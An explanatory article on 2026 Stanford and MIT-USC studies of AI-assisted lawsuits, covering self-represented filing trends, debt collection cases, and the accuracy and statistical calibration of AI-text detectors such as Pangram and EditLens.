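# AI-assisted lawsuits in US state and federal courts: what the 2026 Stanford and MIT-USC studies show

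## The two studies and the courts they examined

AI-assisted litigation is the use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, to prepare documents for a court case. In 2026, two groups of American researchers tried to measure how common it had become in civil lawsuits.

A Stanford University team studied state courts. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that more than a third of the 2026 lawsuits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection cases, show signs of AI-assisted writing. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* puts the Santa Clara figure near zero in 2022.

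The other study, *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026), looked at federal courts. It found that cases in which someone had no lawyer made up 16.8% of federal civil filings in fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), after nearly two decades at about 11%. Both percentages exclude prisoners' cases. A separate study, *The New Pro Se*, found nearly the same rise. Shah and Levy also ran a sample of federal lawsuits through a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be AI-generated, and it flagged 18% of those from early 2026.

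The one-third figure for California and the 18% figure for federal court cover different courts and different mixes of cases. The 16.8% figure does not measure AI use.

### Who wrote the papers

*Detection Objection*, the Stanford paper, covers four state courts. The researchers, who include the law professor Dan Ho (Focal News, *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged*, 2026), work at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) and the university's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab). HAI announced the paper on 19 November 2026. The researchers tuned their detectors on real filings in which judges had caught invented citations. According to KQED, they say nobody had tried to measure AI use in state trial courts before.

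Anand Shah is a doctoral student at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and Joshua Levy is a doctoral student in economics at the University of Southern California (USC). They posted their paper, dated 20 March 2026, on SSRN, an online repository for unpublished research. It draws on records of more than 4.5 million federal civil cases going back to fiscal 2005. Shah and Levy used a detector made by Pangram Labs and thank the company for access to it. 404 Media's *People Using AI to Represent Themselves in Court Are Clogging the System* described the paper as a preprint that had not yet been peer reviewed, and Shah lists it on his website as a working paper. It still drew a good deal of attention, helped by a New York Times article in late May, according to Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI*.

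The figures here come from the version on Shah's website. Shah and Levy dated it March 2026, but one footnote links to a Reuters article of 7 April, so they must have revised it after that. There may be a newer version. In August, eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) relayed a count of 29,323 self-represented suits for 2026 "as of May", next to the paper's counts for earlier years, but the March version's yearly counts stop at fiscal 2025.

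### Complaints and self-representation

A complaint is the document that opens a civil lawsuit. The plaintiff, the party who sues, uses it to set out the facts, the legal claims and what the court should order. A federal complaint must also explain why a federal court has the power to hear the dispute. Both teams ran their detectors only on complaints, so the percentages exclude any AI text in defendants' answers or in either side's later motions.

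People who take part in a case without a lawyer are called self-represented, or "pro se." Congress wrote the right to self-representation in federal court into the Judiciary Act of 1789, before the Bill of Rights was ratified. Judges must read self-represented people's filings charitably, and they often overlook technical defects. Many federal districts also run self-help centers. Even so, Shah and Levy write, people without lawyers consistently do worse than people with them, including in cases of the same type in the same court.

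A plaintiff who cannot afford or find a lawyer can choose not to sue, but a defendant is already in the case and must either hire a lawyer or go without one. If AI makes it easier to start a lawsuit, the effect should appear among plaintiffs without lawyers, and Shah and Levy found nearly all of the growth among them.

Shah and Levy left prisoners out because prisoners file under different rules and for different reasons. Most self-represented cases in federal court come from prisoners, who challenge their convictions or the conditions they live in, as TechSpot explains. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* includes prisoners and puts the self-represented share at about a third of all new federal civil suits and appeals. Most of the difference between that figure and the 16.8% given in other articles comes from excluding prisoners. Shah and Levy also removed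 organized mass litigation, such as the thousands of near-identical suits that can follow a product recall.

### State and federal trial courts

The United States has separate federal and state court systems. The 94 federal district courts mainly hear civil cases that involve federal law or the federal government, or that are between parties from different states with more than $75,000 at stake. State and local courts hear nearly everything else, including divorces, evictions, unpaid bills and most business disputes.

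Shah and Levy put the state and local share of civil litigation at over 90%, and raw counts suggest it is higher still. State courts took in 12.5 million civil cases in 2023, according to National Center for State Courts (NCSC) figures in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts*. Federal district courts receive about 300,000 a year, including prisoner cases, according to the ABA Journal, or roughly one civil suit in forty. Estimates of the state total vary. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a Stanford paper, gives 15 million, which would make the federal share smaller. A finding about federal courts therefore concerns a small and unusual part of American litigation. The Stanford team's four courts belong to the much larger state and local system, but they are a small part of it.

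Federal court is also harder to enter. Filing a federal suit costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts. A federal complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible, or a judge can dismiss it at the outset. Most state courts accept "notice pleading", under which the complaint only has to tell the other side what the dispute is about.

Shah and Levy infer from these hurdles that if AI has drawn self-represented people into federal court, its effect in state courts is "likely larger still". This is a reasonable guess, but their paper has no state data to test it. The inference is also weaker for California than for the average state. They say the largest states, including California, charge fees comparable to the federal fee, so the Stanford team's two Bay Area counties are not cheap places to sue. Most states use notice pleading, but that does not establish what a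 California judge requires.

People appear without a lawyer far more often in state court than in federal court. In federal court, the rate outside prisons stayed near 11% for so long that earlier researchers called it "remarkably unremarkable". *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* reports that roughly three-quarters of state civil cases involve at least one person who cannot afford a lawyer. In many state cases, most clearly in debt collection, the person without a lawyer is the one being sued, so the figure does not mean that people without lawyers wrote three-quarters of the complaints.

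### Debt collection suits

Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* (2025) estimates that creditors and companies that buy unpaid debts filed up to 4.7 million suits in state courts in 2022. That could be as much as two-fifths of the 11.3 million civil cases that the NCSC counted in state courts that year. The share is higher in some places. McClendon and Kallattil (2024), in *Third-party debt collectors and debt buyers dominate Oregon's civil courts*, found that debt suits made up 52% of the civil docket in Oregon's circuit courts in 2022, nearly three times the share of evictions.

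Massachusetts courts received 146,000 consumer debt cases in 2025, over 60% more than two years before, and nine companies filed more than three-quarters of them, according to court data reported by GBH News (2026). Those companies averaged over 12,000 suits each that year, most of them in small claims court, over sums ranging from hundreds to thousands of dollars. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* reports that defendants in California respond in less than 9% of debt collection cases. In Oregon, McClendon and Kallattil found that defendants in these cases almost always lack a lawyer.

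A debt collector that sues 12,000 people a year presumably works from a template, so its complaints are little evidence of whether ordinary people or their lawyers have taken up AI. Because such complaints could dominate the results, there is a good case for excluding them. But this means the Stanford study's headline figure of "more than a third" is a share of non-debt complaints only. In a county where debt suits were half of all civil filings, a third of the remainder would be a sixth of the total, not counting any AI use by the collectors themselves.

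Debt collection also makes it harder to infer AI's influence from the rising number of state lawsuits. NCSC's *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*, which uses preliminary figures from about 20 states and territories, shows the growth concentrated in contract disputes, small claims and debt collection. The State Justice Institute also traced the 2024 rise in civil filings to an 11% increase in contract cases, many of which are filed by debt collectors. State filings can therefore rise for reasons unrelated to people drafting their own complaints with a chatbot.

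### Three quantities that press reports run together

Coverage of the two studies often conflates the share of complaints that contain AI-assisted text, the number of self-represented lawsuits, and the number of lawsuits that nobody would have filed if generative AI had not been available.

Both teams estimated the share of complaints with AI-assisted text, meaning text that an AI model wrote wholly or partly, even if a person later edited it. The Stanford team did so for its four state courts, and Shah and Levy for a sample of 1,600 federal complaints. This share can rise without any increase in lawsuits if lawyers start using AI to draft complaints they would have filed anyway. In Santa Clara, about a third of the complaints that attorneys filed showed signs of AI, according to Focal News. The "flooding" in the title of Stanford HAI's announcement is therefore possible, but the percentages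 cannot confirm it. Stanford HAI acknowledges in the second half of the title that proving it "is another matter".

Only Shah and Levy counted self-represented lawsuits. They used court records, which show whether each side had a lawyer but not how anyone wrote the documents, so their 16.8% figure includes people who never used a chatbot.

Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* makes the opposite mistake. It cites the 1,600 complaints as evidence that a growing percentage of self-represented filings show signs of AI use, and eDiscovery Today repeats this claim. But the sample included complaints by both lawyers and self-represented plaintiffs, and Shah and Levy judge that it leans toward the lawyers. The 18% is therefore a figure for federal complaints in general, not for the proportion of self-represented plaintiffs who used AI.

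Neither team measured additional lawsuits, meaning those that would not have been filed without AI, although most of the worry about overwhelmed courts depends on that number. Self-represented people were involved in 41,490 federal suits in fiscal 2025, which is 18,280 more than the average of 23,210 a year before 2023. Some of that increase may have come from people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer, or whom hard times would have pushed into court anyway. The self-represented count also excludes additional lawsuits brought by attorneys, such as when someone learns from a chatbot that they have a valid claim and then hires a lawyer.

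Individual stories don't establish whether AI led to additional lawsuits either. Law360 describes Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager who wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He approached about 80 lawyers and legal organizations, found nobody to take the cases, and drafted the complaints with AI in early 2025. His suits are strong candidates for additional lawsuits, but someone that determined might have written the complaints without AI.

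Shah and Levy call their paper "necessarily descriptive" and say it does not estimate a causal effect, though they think the rise is hard to explain without AI. Jason Tashea, who directs technology and data work at the NCSC, is more skeptical. He told Law360 that the important question is whether AI is driving litigation that would not otherwise have come to court, "and no one has been able to answer that question."

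## What it means to call a complaint AI-assisted, and how detectors decide

Both teams' percentages depend on what counts as AI-assisted text. The term means text that an AI model wrote wholly or partly. This definition concerns who chose the words, not who thought of the legal claim, knew the facts or checked the result. Not all complaints are easy to classify this way.

A complaint that a chatbot drafts and a lawyer then edits is AI-assisted. A detector can catch this in principle, because some of the model's wording usually survives, but heavier editing leaves less to find. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) tested their detector on AI text that expert editors had revised. Its score, which runs from 0 to 1, fell in 88.9% of the documents, and the average drop was 0.33.

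A litigant might instead ask a chatbot whether she has a case and which laws apply, then write every sentence herself. AI may have shaped her lawsuit more than the lawyer's, and she might never have sued without it. But her complaint contains no AI-assisted text, so a detector that works on wording will usually not flag it. In *IDEALENS* (Rajendhran, Choi et al., 2026), computer science students and faculty wrote 50 stories from outlines of AI-generated ones, without seeing the originals. Pangram 4 flagged 8% of these stories. It flagged 92% of the documents that AI models wrote from full outlines of human work. So a litigant who supplies every fact and demand but leaves the wording to ChatGPT will probably have her complaint counted as AI-assisted.

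A court form with one AI-written paragraph counts as AI-assisted, just like a complaint that AI wrote entirely, because the definition includes text that AI wrote "partly". Whether a detector finds that paragraph depends partly on its length. *Pangram 3.1* (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026) puts the Pangram detector's resolution at about 75 words. A detector can also miss AI-written passages in a longer document. In 2024, the French journal *L'Esprit d'Archimède* published an article that openly included passages by ChatGPT. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram 4.1 classified the whole PDF as 93% human, and that some of ChatGPT's passages were in segments it had labeled human with high confidence.

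Detectors can mistake old boilerplate for AI writing. If a firm has pasted the same paragraph about jurisdiction into its complaints since 2009, that paragraph is not AI-assisted, even if it sounds like a chatbot. But a detector has only the text, with no record of when it was first written. Masrour, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *Pangram 3.3*, warn that templated writing is more prone to false positives than other kinds. And if a chatbot reproduces the firm's paragraph word for word, a detector cannot distinguish the copy from the original.

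The definition is least helpful when someone uses AI to correct a complaint. A tool that fixes a few commas hasn't written part of the complaint in any ordinary sense, but one that rephrases every sentence has. The person using the detector has to decide how much correction between those extremes makes a complaint AI-assisted.

### From document to verdict

Pangram is a commercial detector. Researchers at Pangram Labs and two universities built another detector, EditLens, and released it for others to use. Newer versions of Pangram use the same technique as EditLens. Both detectors are language models retrained to classify text.

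Pangram's developers train their detector on human writing, much of it from before ChatGPT, and on a counterpart to each piece written by an AI model. They call this synthetic mirroring. Because the two versions cover similar subjects, the detector has to learn differences in style. *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) also describes "hard negative mining", in which the developers find human documents that the detector wrongly flags as AI-written and train it further on them.

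EditLens also needed examples of editing. Thai and colleagues assembled 303 instructions of the kind people give a chatbot, such as "Fix any mistakes" or "Make it more descriptive", and had AI models apply them to human-written texts. To measure how much each edit changed the text, they converted the original and edited versions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and computed the distance between the two. They treated a distance below 0.03, about what a corrected typo produces, as no AI editing. The detector learned to predict the amount of change from the edited version alone, since in real use nobody has the original.

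Once trained, Pangram 3.1 processes a long document roughly like this:

1. Software extracts the text from the file. For PDFs it uses a tool called PyMuPDF.
2. The program cuts the text into overlapping windows, because the model can take in only 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time.
3. The model scores each window for AI involvement.
4. Where a score is uncertain, or neighboring windows get different labels, the program cuts finer windows and looks for the boundary between human and AI text.
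5. It joins consecutive sentences with similar scores into longer passages and labels each one human-written, lightly AI-assisted, moderately AI-assisted or AI-generated.

Emi and colleagues adjust the model so that false positives are a fifth as likely as misses. In Pangram 3.3, scores of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 separate the four labels.

If a person wrote one paragraph of a document and a chatbot wrote the next, step 4 is meant to find the boundary between them. If a chatbot reworded a person's whole draft, there is no boundary to find, so it makes more sense to report how heavily the chatbot reworded it. Older versions of Pangram did this badly. Thai and colleagues found that on human text with varying amounts of AI polishing, the Pangram of the time nearly always gave a score close to 0 or 1, while EditLens scores rose with the amount of polishing.

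To count AI-assisted complaints, researchers have to convert each graded score into a yes or a no. When Pangram introduced its assistance labels in late 2025, it turned them off by default for free users, who instead saw lightly assisted text labeled as human and moderately assisted text labeled as AI-generated. A researcher who counts light assistance as AI use would get a higher figure from the same scores than one who follows that default.

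### Thresholds, errors and the correction

A detector's threshold is the score above which its user counts a document as AI-assisted. The detector's false positive rate is the percentage of human-written documents it wrongly flags at that threshold, and its sensitivity is the percentage of AI-assisted documents it correctly flags. Raising the threshold generally lowers both. The best threshold depends on the purpose, so a professor deciding whether to accuse a student should want a higher one than a researcher who can correct for errors afterwards.

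The flagged share is the percentage of documents that the detector marks as AI-assisted. It is not the same as prevalence, the true percentage, because it includes some human documents and misses some AI-assisted ones. With all the quantities written as fractions:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × false positive rate

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains prevalence gives:

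flagged share = false positive rate + prevalence × (sensitivity − false positive rate)

Subtracting the false positive rate from both sides and dividing by the bracket gives the standard correction:

**prevalence = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (sensitivity − false positive rate)**

Suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 350 of 1,000 hypothetical complaints. The estimated prevalence of AI assistance is (0.35 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), which is 40%. At that prevalence, the detector would correctly flag 320 of the 400 AI-assisted complaints and wrongly flag 30 of the 600 human-written ones, for a total of 350.

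Small mistakes in the assumed error rates can change the prevalence estimate substantially. If the sensitivity were 60%, the same 350 flags would imply a prevalence of about 55%. If it were 80% but the false positive rate were 15%, they would imply about 31%. Checking more complaints would not correct these mistakes, because it reduces only the random error in the flagged share. Both rates also have to be measured on documents like the ones under study.

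The false positive rate is easier to measure than sensitivity, because researchers can run the detector on documents from before ChatGPT. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) did this with web pages from an early control period, treating every flag as an error. As a check, it also ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 of those pages, and Pangram flagged two. Measuring sensitivity requires documents that are known to be AI-assisted and were written and edited the way real litigants write and edit, but few complaints come with information about whether AI was used.

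### How accurate detectors are

Current detectors are very accurate on text that is entirely human or entirely AI. Pangram Labs reports a false positive rate of 0.0041% and a sensitivity of 99.66% for Pangram 4, according to The Decoder. Outside tests have found similar accuracy. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Pangram 4.1 had a false positive rate of 0.00% and caught 96.7% of fully AI documents. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested Pangram and a rival, GPTZero, on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false positive rates when only "AI" verdicts counted, but much higher rates when "mixed" verdicts counted too. Also counting GPTZero's less confident verdicts raised its rate about tenfold.

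Detectors differ in how often they flag human writing that AI has edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested them on abstracts of academic papers from 2013 to 2015. The detectors flagged none of the originals, but after an AI model lightly edited the abstracts, Pangram flagged 64% and GPTZero 38%. Rajendhran and colleagues report that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of student essays after minor AI corrections and 94.3% after an AI rewrite that kept the content. Whether these flags are mistakes depends on the definition of AI-assisted text. The rewritten essays are AI-assisted, so flagging them is correct. The corrected essays are borderline, and because the detector flags about half of them, any estimate of AI-assisted writing depends on how many people use AI only to tidy their prose.

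People can also disguise AI text with "humanizer" programs, which reword it to sound less like a chatbot. In the abstracts study, fewer than 4% of AI rewrites remained detectable after this treatment. Pangram Labs says version 4 of its detector catches 98.83% of text from 13 common humanizers. These results may differ because the tests used different detector versions and humanizers. Most litigants have little reason to use a humanizer unless a court's rules make them want to hide their AI use.

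Court documents usually reach researchers as PDFs, often scanned ones. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) tested how the format affects detection, using mathematical papers. They had leading AI models rewrite passages from papers written before ChatGPT, then ran Pangram 4 on the results in different forms: the original typesetting code (LaTeX), text PyMuPDF extracted from a PDF, and text optical character recognition (OCR) read from an image of the page. The table shows the percentage of AI passages Pangram caught, first with its own labels and then with a threshold they reset to give a false positive rate of 0.1%.

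| Form of the text | Prose, Pangram's labels | Prose, reset threshold | Proofs, Pangram's labels | Proofs, reset threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaTeX source | 79.7% | 90.8% | 36.3% | 87.5% |
| Extracted from PDF | 69.4% | 87.1% | 32.4% | 65.6% |
| OCR from page image | 66.0% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

The prose columns are the better guide to complaints, though they are based on only 500 pairs of passages. Extracting the text from a PDF lowered detection by about ten percentage points, and resetting the threshold more than reversed the drop. The page images were also clean, so detection is likely to be worse on a photocopied complaint with a clerk's stamp and numbered lines.

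Good detectors also disagree with each other. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) took 500 articles that an older version of Pangram had labeled AI and 500 it had labeled human, and ran them through GPTZero. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram labeled AI and GPTZero labeled human. Nobody knows whether people or AI wrote the articles, so the comparison can't show which detector was right, but a study that used GPTZero would have reported less AI.

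In criticizing Shah and Levy's reliance on Pangram, Georgetown Law cites two well-known objections to detectors, both from 2023 and based on earlier programs. A Stanford study found that detectors disproportionately flag non-native English speakers, and in another test, paraphrasing cut one detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 flagged none of the 91 texts in a 2023 set of non-native English writing, and one in 600 academic texts that had gone through Google Translate. These results are reassuring, but they are the company's own. Zero errors in 91 texts is also compatible with a true error rate of about 3%, and the model card cautions that developers can train on public test sets. A larger independent test would be worth having, because many people who sue without lawyers may not have English as a first language.

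None of the accuracy figures above comes from legal text. EditLens was trained on reviews, creative writing, educational web pages and news, and its developers used emails to test it on unfamiliar material. Emi and colleagues do not list court filings among the kinds of writing used to train Pangram. Stanford HAI reports that on court filings both detectors either failed or needed extensive tuning, and that one flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints depending on its settings. It attributes this to law's narrow vocabulary and repeated boilerplate, which leave a detector less evidence to use. The near-perfect scores on essays and news therefore should not be used in the correction formula for complaints.

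### Evidence against one filer

*The Department of Justice Is Using AI Detector Pangram Against Defense Attorneys* (Koebler, November 2026) describes a voter fraud prosecution in federal court in Texas. Government lawyers ran several defense filings through Pangram and submitted the results as exhibits. They called the case "defense by ChatGPT" and argued that they should not have to respond to the substance of partly AI-generated briefs.

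The results were mixed, with Pangram labeling some passages human-written. The government argued that most of the human text was quotation from evidence and earlier cases, so that "virtually nothing of substance" came from a person on the defense team. But the defense had already disclosed in some of the filings, as a local rule requires, that a generative AI tool helped prepare portions of them, so for those filings Pangram added little on whether the lawyers used AI. The remaining dispute was about how much thought they had put in, which a detector that works on wording cannot measure. The lawyers could have worked out every argument and had a chatbot write it up, or they could have signed whatever it produced. The judge, Mark Pittman, could decide whether the arguments had merit by reading them, and he rebuked the lawyers for "fundamentally meritless arguments so clearly generated by artificial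 intelligence".

A detector that helps researchers estimate how many complaints are AI-assisted can still be poor evidence that a particular filer used AI. If the invented detector, with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate, checked 1,000 complaints of which only 20 were AI-assisted, it would flag 16 of those 20 and 49 of the 980 written without AI. The flagged share would be 6.5%, which the correction would reduce to the true 2%. Yet about three-quarters of the flagged filers would have written their complaints without AI. A researcher can subtract the expected number of false flags without knowing which ones they are, but a judge can't apply that correction to a single flagged complaint.

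At 40% prevalence, fewer than one flag in eleven would be wrong. If Pangram's advertised false positive rate held for legal briefs, a flag would be strong evidence that AI wrote some of the text, but Stanford's trouble with court filings is a good reason not to assume the rate holds. The 2024 technical report on Pangram, discussing plagiarism, advised using detection results only alongside other evidence. In the Texas case, that other evidence was the lawyers' own disclosure, which was stronger than any detector result.

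## Stanford's estimate of AI-assisted complaints in state courts

*Detection Objection*, the Stanford study, compares recent complaints from four county courts with those filed before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. KQED and Focal News report results for two of the courts, those of Santa Clara and San Francisco counties. Santa Clara County includes much of Silicon Valley, and San Francisco is home to several leading AI companies, so people there may well have started using AI sooner than people elsewhere.

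The figures for both counties exclude debt collection cases. The number of these cases is one reason to exclude them, and collectors' use of templates is another. If a collector asked a chatbot to reword its template, thousands of complaints would change from human-written to AI-assisted on the same day, and a study that included them would partly measure one company's decision.

### One detector, 10% to 98%

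One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the 2026 complaints from Santa Clara, depending on its settings. Stanford HAI calls this "a cautionary tale" for anyone who uses detectors on specialized kinds of writing.

The threshold is the most obvious setting, but others could matter too. A detector scores a long document in passages, and someone has to decide how many must be flagged before the whole document counts as flagged. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 2% of human-written passages. If its errors were independent, a human-written complaint of 40 passages would have a 55% chance of at least one false flag. A researcher who counted every complaint with a flagged passage as AI-assisted would then wrongly count more than half of these human-written complaints. Requiring flags on half the passages would reduce that to almost none. Real errors tend to cluster in the same documents, which would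 narrow the gap between the two methods, but it could still be large.

The same prevalence can produce flagged shares of 10% and 98%, depending on the detection setting. If 35% of the complaints were AI-assisted, a strict setting that caught 28% of these and wrongly flagged 0.3% of the rest would flag about 10% of all complaints. A loose setting that caught every AI-assisted complaint and wrongly flagged 97% of the rest would flag about 98%.

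The correction formula can in principle recover the 35% from either result, but the loose setting is useless in practice because tiny differences in the false positive rate change the answer greatly. With a flagged share of 98% and perfect sensitivity, a false positive rate of 96% implies a prevalence of 50%, a rate of 97% implies 33%, and a rate of 98% implies zero.

Running the detector on complaints filed before ChatGPT would reveal a setting this loose, but not one that is too strict, because a detector that misses most AI text would also flag almost nothing from 2019. Identifying an overly strict setting requires testing the detector on filings known to contain AI-written text.

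Shah and Levy's first recommendation was that others repeat their federal study on state court data. Georgetown Law objected that the weaknesses of detectors made the study a poor model to copy, and said the tools offer "a limited signal, not a verdict." The Santa Clara result supports that objection when researchers use a detector's default settings. It doesn't rule out using detectors on state complaints, which the Stanford team went on to do after calibrating them.

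### PhantomDocket

The Stanford team found its known AI filings in a public database of cases in which judges accuse someone of using fictitious citations or admonish them for it. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at the business school HEC Paris, set up the database in April 2025. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with plausible names and reference numbers, and people include them in filings without looking them up.

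The database has grown quickly. Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reports 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. By April 2026, Charlotin had more than 1,200 cases, about 800 of them from American courts, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). He told OPB that ten cases from ten different courts had recently come in on a single day.

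According to Focal News, the researchers calibrated their tools on nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had flagged fake citations. They combined filings from Charlotin's database with control documents to create PhantomDocket, a benchmark anyone can use to test a detector. A good detector should score the filings with fake citations high and the controls low.

The filings in PhantomDocket come from real disputes. The people who filed them used whatever tool they had and edited the output as much or as little as they liked. Generating filings with a chatbot would have been easier, and researchers would have known exactly which words the model wrote. But they would also have chosen the model, the instructions and the amount of editing, and litigants may choose differently.

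The controls matter as much as the AI filings. If the filings with fake citations were all briefs by people without lawyers, and the controls were all complaints by law firms, a detector could separate the two groups without recognizing AI. Stanford HAI describes the controls as "carefully crafted", which presumably means they were designed to avoid this kind of problem.

### ScoreMix

PhantomDocket provides examples of AI-assisted filings. The researchers used a method called ScoreMix to turn detector scores for thousands of unlabeled complaints into a percentage. Stanford HAI says ScoreMix calibrates a detector's outputs to report the prevalence of filings "more similar to the hallucinated filings than to those written before ChatGPT."

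The name and the description point to what statisticians call a mixture model. Human-written filings produce a certain spread of detector scores, with most of them low and a few high. Filings known to involve AI produce a different spread. If a new batch of complaints contains some of each, its scores should look like a blend of the two spreads, and the proportions of the blend give the prevalence. In its standard form, which ScoreMix may refine, the equation is:

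**new(s) = p × AI(s) + (1 − p) × human(s)**

Here s is a detector score, and new(s), AI(s) and human(s) are the fractions of new complaints, known AI filings and pre-ChatGPT filings that receive that score. The researcher tries different values of p, the unknown prevalence, and keeps the one whose blend of AI and human scores comes closest to the scores of the new complaints.

The table shows an invented example with only three possible scores. The first two rows show how the detector scores the two reference groups. The next three show the blends that different values of p would produce, and the last shows the scores of 1,000 new complaints.

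| | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filings from before ChatGPT | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Known AI filings | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Blend with p = 20% | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| Blend with p = 40% | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Blend with p = 60% | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| New complaints | 52% | 21% | 27% |

The blend with p = 40% matches the new complaints, so an estimated 400 of the 1,000 are AI-assisted. Real scores never match a blend exactly, so a common method is maximum likelihood, which picks the value of p that would make the observed scores most probable.

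The example also shows how calibration deals with arbitrary thresholds. Counting only high scores gives a flagged share of 27%, and counting middle scores too gives 48%. The correction formula gives 40% in both cases. The calculation is (0.27 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) for the high scores and (0.48 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) for the middle and high scores together. The mixture model extends this correction to the whole range of scores, so nobody has to pick a threshold.

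A mixture model estimates the share of AI-assisted complaints without classifying individual complaints. Stanford HAI's phrase "more similar to" could suggest a cruder procedure, in which the researchers label each complaint by the reference group its score more closely resembles and then count the labels. In the example, this would give 48% and overstate the true share, because middle and high scores are both more common among the AI filings.

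Researchers have an established technique for estimating a proportion across a collection of texts without classifying each one. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026) describes work from 2024 that used maximum likelihood to estimate that a language model had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences just after ChatGPT's release. That range is a share of text, whereas Stanford's figures are shares of complaints. If AI wrote a tenth of every complaint in a county, the share of text would be 10% and the share of complaints 100%.

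### Results by county and type of filer

The rise from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026 is for Santa Clara County alone. KQED reports the 2026 figure for Santa Clara and San Francisco combined, so it is unclear whether San Francisco passed a third by itself.

The rise was steepest among people without lawyers. Focal News reports that 19% of self-represented complaints in Santa Clara showed signs of AI in 2024 and 72% in 2026. About a third of attorneys' complaints showed such signs, and the county's overall share is not much higher, so attorneys must have filed most of the county's complaints.

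The share of self-represented complaints showing signs of AI could have risen from 19% to 72% in two years because people who would have sued anyway started using AI, or because AI made it possible for new people to sue. New people alone could explain the rise only if self-represented filings had nearly tripled. Of every 100 self-represented complaints in 2024, 81 showed no signs of AI. If 81 people again wrote their complaints without AI in 2026, and those complaints made up only 28% of the total, the total would be about 289. Unless filings in Santa Clara grew by about that much, many of the people behind the 72% would previously have written their complaints without AI.

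Focal News gives the 19% and the 72% without margins of error, which depend on the number of complaints. For a simple count, a 72% share would have a margin of about nine percentage points with 100 complaints and about four with 500. Correcting for detector errors widens the margin. In the invented example with 1,000 complaints, the share with high scores has a margin of just under three points, but the prevalence calculated from it has a margin of five. Even if both of Stanford's figures had margins of 15 points, the increase among self-represented people would be far too large for sampling error to explain.

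The near-zero figure for 2022 is a useful check on false positives, because hardly anyone could have used ChatGPT to write a complaint that year. The check is more reassuring if the researchers used older complaints as the human baseline, since the method could then have wrongly flagged the 2022 complaints as AI-assisted. If the baseline was the 2022 complaints themselves, a result near zero was almost guaranteed. Either way, the check doesn't measure how much AI-assisted text the method misses.

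### Whether the estimates are conservative

Stanford HAI calls the estimates "calibrated, robust, and conservative", which implies that the true shares are probably higher. The main reason to believe this is that someone careless enough to file a brief with fake citations has probably not rewritten much of the chatbot's prose either. PhantomDocket's AI filings are therefore likely to contain more unedited AI text than complaints by a lawyer who uses AI for a first draft and revises it thoroughly. ScoreMix would count some of that lawyer's complaints as human-written.

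In the invented example, suppose 40% of the new complaints are AI-assisted, but only half of those resemble the known AI filings. People have edited the other half so well that 50% of them get low scores, 30% middle scores and 20% high scores. The new complaints as a whole would then have 60% low, 21% middle and 19% high scores. The best-fitting blend of the two reference groups would give a prevalence estimate of about 27%, compared with the true 40%.

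This argument is stronger because Charlotin's database includes a filing only if a chatbot invents a citation, the filer misses it, someone else catches it, and a judge writes about it. People who catch invented citations before filing don't appear in it. Filers also have growing reasons to be careful. OPB reports that a federal court ordered an Oregon lawyer to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs over AI-generated errors. As more lawyers check their citations, the database will represent a smaller share of AI use.

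Changes in the technology probably lower the estimates too. Most of the 712 decisions in the earlier count date from 2025, so people must have written the underlying filings with chatbots from that year or earlier. Some of the 2026 complaints come from newer models. The researchers expect detection to become harder "as language models are trained to mimic human text and style", according to KQED. If the newer models' writing is already harder to recognize, ScoreMix will count some of their complaints as human-written.

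But the estimates could also be too high, because a fake citation doesn't prove that AI wrote the surrounding prose. A litigant might write her own brief and ask a chatbot only for supporting cases. PhantomDocket would include her filing as a known AI filing, although a detector would score it much like a human one. Filings like hers would lower the AI group's scores, so ScoreMix's estimate of the AI share would have to be larger to account for the high scores among new complaints.

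If a fraction c of the known AI filings score like human writing, the method divides the true prevalence by 1 − c. If a fifth of the filings were mislabeled in this way, a true prevalence of 40% would come out as 50%. Whether Stanford's estimates are conservative therefore depends on which is more common, AI-assisted complaints that people have edited more heavily than the filings in PhantomDocket or PhantomDocket filings whose prose is mostly human. I think the first probably has the larger effect for lawyers, because editing is part of their job.

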